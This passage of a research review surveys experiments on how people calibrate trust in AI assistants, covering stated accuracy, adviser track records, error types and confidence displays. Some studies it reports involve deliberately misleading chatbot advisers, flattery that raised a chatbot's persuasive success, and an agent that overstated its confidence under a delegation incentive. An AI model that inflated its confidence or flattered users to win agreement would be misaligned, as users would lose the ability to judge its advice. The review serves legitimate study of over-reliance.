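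Case-wise indices need a lot of data. If a participant rates 40 answers and the researcher sorts them into ten bins, each bin holds about four. Suppose each answer in a bin has an 80% chance of being right and the participant rates it at 80%. With four answers, the bin's accuracy will differ from the rating by 16 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Steyvers and colleagues therefore calculated expected calibration error for groups rather than individuals.

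### A skin-cancer study with six benchmarks

A researcher who subtracts accuracy from trust must also decide which measure of accuracy to use. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with six measures of accuracy. In October 2025 they showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each screen showed the image, a score for the likelihood of melanoma (a skin cancer), a score for how reliable the AI's prediction was on that kind of image, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They also completed the Trust in AI Scale before and after the task. The 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

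The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five introductions. One showed no examples of the AI's predictions, one showed confident predictions, one showed unconfident predictions, and one showed both. The fifth also showed both, and explained a limitation by showing that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the AI's prediction. Each participant also received one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI's performance varied between sets.

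The six benchmarks included the AI's overall accuracy, which the introduction had described to participants, and four measures of the AI's performance on the cases each person saw:

- accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right
- precision, the share of melanoma predictions that were right
- recall, the share of actual melanomas that the AI detected
- F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall

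Average case-wise trust was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. It differed significantly from every benchmark except accuracy on the cases seen, and this held for all five introductions. Ventura and colleagues doubt that this means people worked out how often the AI was right, because the models with this benchmark did not explain the ratings unusually well. With six benchmarks, one may lie close to the average rating by chance. Scores on the Trust in AI Scale were closest to recall, so the benchmark that seemed to fit also depended on the questionnaire.

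The three case-wise ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust correlated at 0.93 with perceived trustworthiness and at 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and the latter two correlated at 0.91. These correlations are only between ratings, so they don't show whether participants could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants may have treated trust in a single prediction as little more than the chance that it was right, or they may have stopped distinguishing between three similar sliders. Either way, researchers gain little by asking all three questions.

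The cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. The table gives the percentage of variance each explained, first in the ratings and then in the gaps between ratings and benchmarks, averaged over the benchmarks.

| | Trust in AI Scale | Case-wise trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: package of cases | 0.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Ratings: added by introduction | 2.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
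| Gaps: package of cases | 12.4% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Gaps: added by introduction | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Ventura and colleagues take the large figures for the packages as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI was doing. Much of the effect may be arithmetic, because a package's benchmark is part of every gap calculated for that package. The gaps would therefore differ between packages even if nobody noticed anything. Suppose the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.08 across packages, and ratings had the same average in every package and the standard deviation of 0.13 that the study found. The packages would then explain 0.08² ÷ (0.08² + 0.13²) = 27% of the variance in the signed gap. The ratings themselves are a better measure of what people noticed, and the packages explained less than 7% of their variance.

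Surprisingly, people whose introduction explained the AI's limitation trusted it more than people who saw no examples, with average case-wise trust ratings of 0.73 and 0.67 respectively. The explanation may not have caused the difference, because the first group also saw examples. Whether the extra trust improved calibration depended on the benchmark. For case-wise trust, the two groups' calibration gaps differed significantly on only three of the six benchmarks.

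Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 percentage points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The researchers could not fit reliable models of calibration over time, so it may still have improved. Participants would have found it hard to improve, though, because they did not learn which predictions were right.

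Participants judged only the AI and made no diagnosis of their own, before or after seeing its prediction, so the study has no measure of team accuracy. It can show how close people's trust was to a benchmark, but not whether trust closer to that benchmark would have led to fewer missed melanomas.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

All the gap indices assume that trust should match accuracy. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show why the best level of trust can also depend on what the person already knows. Suppose the bookkeeper and the assistant both use the same guidebook to classify a cost. If the guidebook is out of date, both will be wrong, so the assistant's agreement adds little. A bookkeeper who treats the assistant's answer as an independent opinion counts the guidebook twice, a mistake Kong and colleagues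 call correlation neglect.

In their model, a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI each see a number of clues. The overlap is

λ = clues that both have ÷ clues that the AI has

Each side's evidence becomes a single number, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other, with a size that reflects its strength. A person who ignores the overlap completely adds the two numbers, after multiplying the AI's by a trust weight β:

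combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

A β of 1 means that the person takes the AI's evidence at full strength. The chance of a correct decision is then Φ(*r*), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve and

*r* = (τ<sub>H</sub> + β × τ<sub>A</sub>) ÷ √[2 × (τ<sub>H</sub> + β² × τ<sub>A</sub> + 2 × β × λ × τ<sub>A</sub>)]

Here τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> are the capabilities of the person and the AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time when working alone has a capability of 0.55, and an accuracy of 80% gives a capability of 1.42. The last term under the square root is the penalty for counting shared clues twice, and it grows with both trust and overlap.

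It follows from the model that the best trust weight for someone who ignores the overlap is

best β = τ<sub>H</sub> × (1 − λ) ÷ (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ × τ<sub>A</sub>)

The table applies these formulas to a bookkeeper and an assistant with accuracies of 70% and 80%, one way round and then the other.

| Bookkeeper alone | Assistant alone | Overlap λ | Team accuracy with β = 1 | Best β | Team accuracy with best β |
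|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 0 | 83.9% | 1 | 83.9% |
| 70% | 80% | 0.35 | 79.1% | 6.6 | 80.1% |
| 80% | 70% | 0 | 83.9% | 1 | 83.9% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.90 | 79.1% | 0.15 | 80.1% |

With no overlap, taking the assistant's evidence at full strength is best, and the team beats both of its members. In the second row, the assistant is better than the bookkeeper and already has most of the bookkeeper's clues, so the bookkeeper should give its evidence far more weight than their own. In the last row, the assistant is weaker and has little to add. A bookkeeper who gives its evidence full weight does worse than they would alone, and low trust removes almost all of that loss. Low trust helps here because it compensates for failing to allow for the overlap. A bookkeeper who allowed for the overlap correctly could keep β at 1 in every row.

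Calibrating trust can lower a team's accuracy, which makes it an awkward goal. In the last row, training that raised the bookkeeper's β from 0.15 to 1 would bring trust to its nominally correct level but reduce team accuracy by one percentage point. Kong and colleagues suggest also training assistants to supply what their users are likely to miss. In the model, less overlap between assistant and user makes the team more accurate even if the assistant's own accuracy stays the same.

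They tested the model on ChatBench, which records online workers answering questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Overlap λ | 0.071 | 0.127 |
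| Change in team accuracy with calibrated trust | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The estimated trust weight was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight that is rational under the model. To estimate the effect of better calibration, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that, when the worker and the AI disagreed, selected the answer more likely to be right given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule selected the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real workers, and raised team accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

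These figures show that the value of more trust differs between AIs, but they are a weak test of how the model treats overlap. Overlap was small with both AIs, and the data ruled out workers ignoring it completely but could not establish how well they allowed for it. The low trust weight may also be less irrational than it looks, because Kong and colleagues calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at each question, while workers saw only a conversation with the AI. The researchers also inferred the weight from people's decisions without a trust questionnaire, so by the usual definitions it measures reliance rather than trust.

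### Decisions without a known right answer

Every index above requires a figure for how often the AI is right. Benk and Sokol object that this figure is unavailable for many decisions. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large-world problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown and may be impossible to know.

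A researcher can subtract an assistant's accuracy from a user's trust rating when the task is a small-world problem, such as checking whether an invoice adds up. For a large-world problem, such as whether a firm should open a second shop, nobody could calculate how often the assistant's advice is right, because the firm never sees what would have happened otherwise. If the assistant also persuades the owner that growth matters more than free time, the researcher would have two accuracies to subtract from the same trust rating, one for each goal.

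Calibration measures also take the framing of the decision as given. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which Benk and Sokol point out is only one way to handle a hard choice. The owner could instead follow a fixed rule or take a small step first, such as renting a market stall. A trust index measures whether the assistant deserves to be given the decision, but not whether delegating it was sensible. Benk and Sokol argue that experimenters often turn large-world problems into artificial small-world ones so that they can score the answers.

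Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal basis for calibration, such as the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues, would not be enough, because such frameworks work only once someone has settled the options, outcomes and values, which is often the hard part. They would rather judge how well people structure a decision and choose a strategy for it. They admit that this is difficult, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success even if the reasoning behind it was sound, and they offer no index to replace the existing ones.

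Calibration is still quite useful even if it is limited to the well-defined problems for which Benk and Sokol accept it. A developer can test a retuned assistant on invoices and depreciation sums, and a bad result is a reason for concern whatever happens with harder questions. A good result is less informative, because trust that fits the assistant's record on depreciation may not fit its advice about a second shop, where the owner has no record to go by.

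## When the AI's accuracy or type of error differs

A user can learn how accurate an AI is from a figure the developer states, or by finding out which of its answers were right. Experiments have tested both, as well as cases where people have neither.

### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made 40 predictions, saw a model's prediction each time and could then change their own. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After the first 20, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

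Before this screen, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variance in how often people switched to the model's answer, and 4.9% of the variance in their trust ratings. Afterwards it explained only 1.4% and 0.8%. Participants rated their trust for both halves at the end, so the score may have affected how they remembered the first half.

A later experiment by Yin and colleagues, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions (55%, 80% or 100%), then gave everyone the same predictions. The accuracy people saw affected how often they switched to the model's predictions and how much they trusted it, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

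Simply stating an accuracy figure can also raise trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a machine more when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they were given no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect.

### Learning from an adviser's record

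Jones and colleagues tested larger differences in accuracy, with advisers that could argue their case. The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers noted whether the participant switched. The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 students, and the fourth had 263 decision-makers from an online panel. The table shows how many participants switched, by the adviser's track record.

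| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Fifth question | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | Participant sure | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | Participant sure | 51% | 45% | – |

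In experiment 3, participants who were told the correct answers as feedback followed the always-right adviser far more often than the always-wrong one. Those who received no feedback followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose at random who received feedback, so differences between the groups of students are unlikely to explain the results.

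In experiment 3, the adviser's fifth answer was wrong for everyone, so every switch to it was a case of over-reliance. Feedback lowered over-reliance on the always-wrong adviser (21% with feedback, 48% without) but raised it for the previously reliable adviser (67% with feedback, 38% without). Participants had good reason to trust an adviser with a perfect record, but that trust led many of them to give up a correct answer. If the adviser had stayed as accurate as its record, the same trust would have helped them. The fifth question therefore measures what people learned from the record, but not whether that learning improves team accuracy in ordinary use.

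Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. In experiment 1, where they received feedback, the average ratings were 4.1 for the always-right adviser, 3.9 for the half-right one and 2.5 for the always-wrong one. The switch rates in the same experiment were 95%, 80% and 61%, respectively, so most participants still switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer despite rating it poorly.

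Participants may have switched to the chatbot's answer because they had little confidence in their own. They felt especially unsure about the fifth question in experiment 1, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. High expectations of chatbots could also have contributed. Suppose a participant starts with as much faith in chatbots as someone who has seen one answer 8 of 10 questions correctly. After four wrong answers, that record would be 8 of 14, or 57%, which is still above half, and after four right answers it would be 12 of 14, or 86%.

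Experiment 4 compared a chatbot with human advisers, and its results would fit high initial trust. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% switched to the chatbot's answer and 50% to a human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. A good record still mattered more for the chatbot than for human advisers, possibly because the humans could not explain even correct answers convincingly.

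In experiment 2, where participants received no feedback, the ratings were 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, and these differences could be due to chance. Participants still judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two, but this judgement had no visible effect on how often they switched.

Participants could also tell some wrong answers from right ones. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, the chatbot won 81% of disagreements without feedback when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet resisting wrong answers did not make participants more sceptical of the always-wrong adviser by the fifth conversation. Across all four experiments, right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point among those who were 50% confident. People often consult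 an AI about things they don't know, and that is when they are least able to spot its mistakes.

These experiments involved five short conversations in one sitting, with no reward for accuracy. A real assistant is rarely wrong every time, and its errors are usually not deliberate, as these advisers' were. Participants were poor at telling mistakes from deception. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

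### Advice that is always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could decline to answer any question. In the first four experiments, those with access to the AI could ask for its advice, and in the last one the advice appeared automatically. The table shows how often people declined.

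| Experiment | No AI, no reward | AI, no reward | No AI, reward | AI, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiments that scored correctness, people who weren't rewarded for accuracy were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with the AI. With the AI, they answered more questions but got fewer right, so its answers must have replaced some that they would have got right on their own.

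Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI or a reward, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were correct, so the two almost matched. With the AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%.

A reward reduced the gap only a little. Participants in the reward groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5, which would justify answering, but they were overconfident. By the reported averages, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without the AI. Participants with the AI asked for advice slightly less often when there was a reward, on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44.

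A design with only wrong advice can measure over-reliance but not calibration. Nobody in these experiments used a more accurate AI, so the results can't show whether trust or reliance would have risen with accuracy. They also can't show whether people could tell right advice from wrong, because the AI gave almost no right advice. Someone who follows everything an AI suggests would look the same as someone who usually spots bad advice but missed it this time. The experiments also measured people's confidence in their answers, not their trust in the AI.

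The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, but participants may have had reason to expect better advice. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right. With a reliable AI, a fall in these answers from 36% to 6% could be an improvement.

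Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. A hidden prompt made a chatbot answer some reasoning puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, and participants could choose whether to consult it. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot were right about 46% of the time. Those with access were right 71% of the time when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

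Participants who opened the chat followed more than 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these give a *d*′ of about 0.4, part of which must come from people's own knowledge of the puzzles. Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the chatbot could still have helped them overall. It raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong. If people used it the same way whatever its accuracy, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than 38% (15/40) of the time. The same readiness to follow advice that did so much damage in the film experiments would raise accuracy with an assistant that is usually right.

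### False alarms and misses

The invoice checker in the earlier example was equally accurate at both alert thresholds but made different kinds of error.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty invoices flagged (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Sound invoices flagged (of 80) | 2 | 8 |
| Alerts that are right | 86% | 69% |
| Unflagged invoices that are sound | 91% | 97% |

When the threshold is lowered, a well-calibrated bookkeeper should trust alerts less and the absence of an alert more. A single question about trust in the AI would mix the two, and the answer might not change, so it is better to ask about them separately.

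The bookkeeper's reaction can also cancel the benefit of the change. If the false alarms lead them to ignore one alert in three, without knowing which alerts are false, they will catch 12 of the 20 faulty invoices. They would have caught the same number at the high threshold by checking every alert.

The better threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the 12 extra alerts at the low threshold take an hour. But the AI also misses six fewer errors, so lowering the threshold saves time overall if a missed error takes more than ten minutes to fix.

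The consequences of errors may also explain a result in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019). The researchers built two versions of an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Each was right on 10 of 20 emails, but one made 8 false alarms and 2 misses, and the other made 2 false alarms and 8 misses. The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, but the 325 participants in the analysis preferred the one with fewer misses. They rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher. Their acceptance of it, which covered things like whether they would use or recommend it, averaged 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the other version.

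Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that false alarms were easier to recover from than misses, because a user could ignore a wrong highlight but had to enter a missed meeting by hand. The number of meeting requests may also have contributed. The reported counts imply that the emails contained 7 real requests in the version with more false alarms and 13 in the version with more misses, so people who used the second version had more meetings to schedule as well as less help with them. Moving a threshold would not change the number of requests, so the experiment is an imperfect test of threshold tuning.

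Research on automation has often found the opposite, that false alarms harm trust and performance more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of these studies used difficult detection tasks, and that a study of easy tasks found both errors affected trust similarly. The setting also matters, since a false alarm might only delay a train while a miss could kill someone.

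Radiologists in a recent survey objected more to false alarms than to missed bleeds. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 43.1% of 65 respondents agreed that the tool rarely missed important bleeding in the skull, but only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A third thought that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. These are opinions about one tool, and it isn't possible to tell whether they are fair without its actual error rates.

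False alarms can mislead people as well as annoy them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). With these false findings, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group contributed only 30 readings per condition. Still, a threshold for flagging findings that suits experts may not suit trainees.

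Greater scepticism towards the AI does not always make up for a badly chosen threshold. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers of breast scans, with a human second reader in both cases. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%), and the second readers dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.

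Trust may depend on how surprising an error is as well as on its type. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Users could therefore trust two equally accurate versions differently if one fails on questions they find easy. Their lower trust in that version would be reasonable if the failures suggested wider problems, but not if both versions were equally good at the questions people need help with.

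### Judging an AI without feedback

People who never learn the correct answers have to judge an AI by other signs, such as whether it agrees with them. In the haemorrhage survey, 50.8% of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, and 3.1% when it did not.

Agreement can be a useful sign if the user knows the subject. On two-option questions, if the user's errors and the AI's are independent,

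agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

where *p* is the user's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. The table shows how often a bookkeeper would agree with a good assistant and a poor one.

| Bookkeeper alone | Agreement with a 90% accurate assistant | Agreement with a 60% accurate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

A bookkeeper who is right 70% of the time will agree more often with the more accurate of two AI assistants, and could come to trust it more without any feedback. A bookkeeper who is guessing can't learn from agreement which assistant is more accurate. If the bookkeeper has misunderstood new tax rules and is right about them only 40% of the time, the less accurate assistant will agree more often and may seem more accurate.

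Jones and colleagues found no calibration without feedback, although some earlier researchers had. The difference could be due to whether an adviser's agreement was informative. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people told good advisers from bad ones partly by how confidently the advisers agreed with them. In Jones and colleagues' own first four conversations, participants were initially wrong on half the questions and every adviser disagreed with them half the time, so agreement contained no information about accuracy. Agreement will sometimes be informative outside the laboratory, so the experiments may understate how well people can judge an AI on familiar subjects.

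Fluency and manner are less dependable signs. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, although they did not vary fluency to test this. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, a chatbot that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of winning the argument. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. More explanation may not help much either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who received no feedback correctly judged whether an AI's answer was right only 60.4% of the time with the best form of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

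Feedback does not have to follow every answer. Participants in the speed-dating experiments saw one summary after 20 predictions, and it changed their trust and their behaviour. A firm could similarly have an accountant check a sample of the assistant's answers each month, then show the bookkeeper the score.

However, the sample would have to be fairly large. Over 20 questions, an assistant that is right 70% of the time has about a 30% chance of scoring at least as well as one that is right 80% of the time. Experiments that compare a perfect adviser with a useless one avoid this problem, but an ordinary update may change accuracy by only a few percentage points. A drop in accuracy partway through use is even harder to notice, because the earlier results are mixed in with the new ones.

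## When the AI's stated confidence changes

When a developer changes how sure an AI sounds but not its answers, its accuracy stays the same but its confidence calibration changes. Confidence calibration is how closely the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI assistant answers 100 questions, each with three possible answers, and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It is right on 45 of 50 familiar questions and 25 of 50 unfamiliar ones. The table shows four ways of presenting the same answers.

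| Display | Confidence on familiar questions (90% right) | Confidence on unfamiliar questions (50% right) | Average confidence (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Overconfident | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Uniform | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first three displays rank the answers in the same order, so a bookkeeper who learned to add or subtract 10 points could use any of them equally well. The uniform display is also well calibrated, because 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right, but it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. It lacks what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains.

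Calibration is easier to repair than a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers can often improve calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores. Rescaling usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged, in which case it cannot improve the separation. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), rescaled confidence scores for GPT-4.1 averaged 53.1% in a puzzle task where the model was right 53.4% of the time. Yet the scores had an AUC of only 0.62, not far above the 0.5 that would result from showing the same confidence for every answer.

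### How well models state their confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports that current language models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so no single correction suits every question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing would get.

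An AI's stated confidence may not be an estimate of its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

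Incentives can also change what a given confidence percentage means. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent answered multiple-choice mathematics questions with an average confidence of 82.2% and an accuracy of 72.6%. When it reported its confidence as part of a delegation game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Of the answers with at least 90% confidence, 86.8% were right outside the game and 74.0% inside it. A user who had learned what "90%" meant outside the game would therefore have trusted such answers too much inside it.

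### The same accuracy with different confidence

Li and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*) tested an AI that was always 70% accurate but stated an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with its stated confidence, and could then change their own. They practised on ten photographs, rated their trust in the AI, and then judged 30 more. Participants were never shown the correct answers.

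The second experiment, with another 126 people, was the same except for the practice phase. Before it began, participants saw a notice stating whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and saw an overall score at the end.

| Experiment | AI's confidence | Trust in its predictions | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
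|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no notice | Underconfident | 4.99 | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 1, no notice | Well calibrated | 5.17 | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 1, no notice | Overconfident | 5.22 | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 2, notice and feedback | Underconfident | 4.42 | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 2, notice and feedback | Well calibrated | 5.01 | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 2, notice and feedback | Overconfident | 4.42 | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

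Misuse measures over-reliance, and disuse measures under-reliance. Both are useful for comparing groups, but a disuse rate of 73% cannot mean that people rejected 73% of the right answers that differed from their own. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so the AI could correct them on at most 35% of photographs. If they had accepted only 27% of those corrections, their accuracy would have risen by at most about 9 points, but it rose by 12.

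In the first experiment, the differences in trust between groups could be due to chance, but the groups clearly behaved differently. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. In both cases, the AI's help improved accuracy by about 5 points less than help from the well-calibrated AI did.

People still benefited from the miscalibrated AIs. If each group would have scored about 65% alone, the gains imply final accuracies of roughly 77% with the well-calibrated AI and 72% with each of the two miscalibrated ones, all above the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

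About three quarters of people recognised the miscalibration in the second experiment, which included the notice and feedback, compared with just over a quarter in the first. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, so the accuracy gain hardly changed. People should have followed the underconfident AI's advice more often than before, but the small increase could be due to chance.

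Trust in the AI's answers also fell. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because users judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill or motivation. The wording of the notices may also have contributed. The example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The example of underconfidence also had a 20-point gap, twice the size of the real one. The experiment combined the notice with feedback, so it cannot show which of them lowered trust.

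A change in the AI's stated confidence may also affect users' confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI stated. The two levels of confidence are then no longer independent, so it is harder for users to settle a disagreement by comparing them.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

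Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger difference between calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but define these terms differently. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles.

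In the experiment, a piece of advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The advice was calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven, and given with medium confidence on the other five. Calibration usually describes many answers together, and a well-calibrated AI will sometimes be wrong at high confidence. The experiment therefore tested whether people do better when the AI's confidence is high for right answers and low for wrong ones than when the reverse is true.

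Accuracy rose between participants' first and final answers by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The 20 points are therefore the combined benefit of the advice and its label, and the difference associated with calibration is 18 points. All participants saw confidence labels, so the experiment cannot show how much unlabelled advice would have raised accuracy.

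Even the 18 points may not be due entirely to the labels. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the calibrated puzzles could have differed in difficulty from the miscalibrated ones. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so correct advice could help a lot, while wrong advice could do little other than harm. A set of puzzles with more correct advice would show a larger gain whatever its labels. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and items may have affected the results, and recommend randomising the order in future.

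When the AI gave right advice with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer were much more likely to keep it than to correct it (an odds ratio of 6.29). When its confidence was high, they were more likely to correct it (0.54). For participants who started with a right answer and received wrong advice, the odds ratio for abandoning their answer was 0.46 at high confidence and 0.14 at low confidence. Low confidence in right advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than high confidence in wrong advice, perhaps because most participants started with a wrong answer and needed the help.

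Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was on a four-point scale. Calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, while high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The AI's stated confidence therefore made about five times as much difference to the ratings as its calibration did. A developer who tuned an assistant for user ratings could get higher ratings by making it sound more certain.

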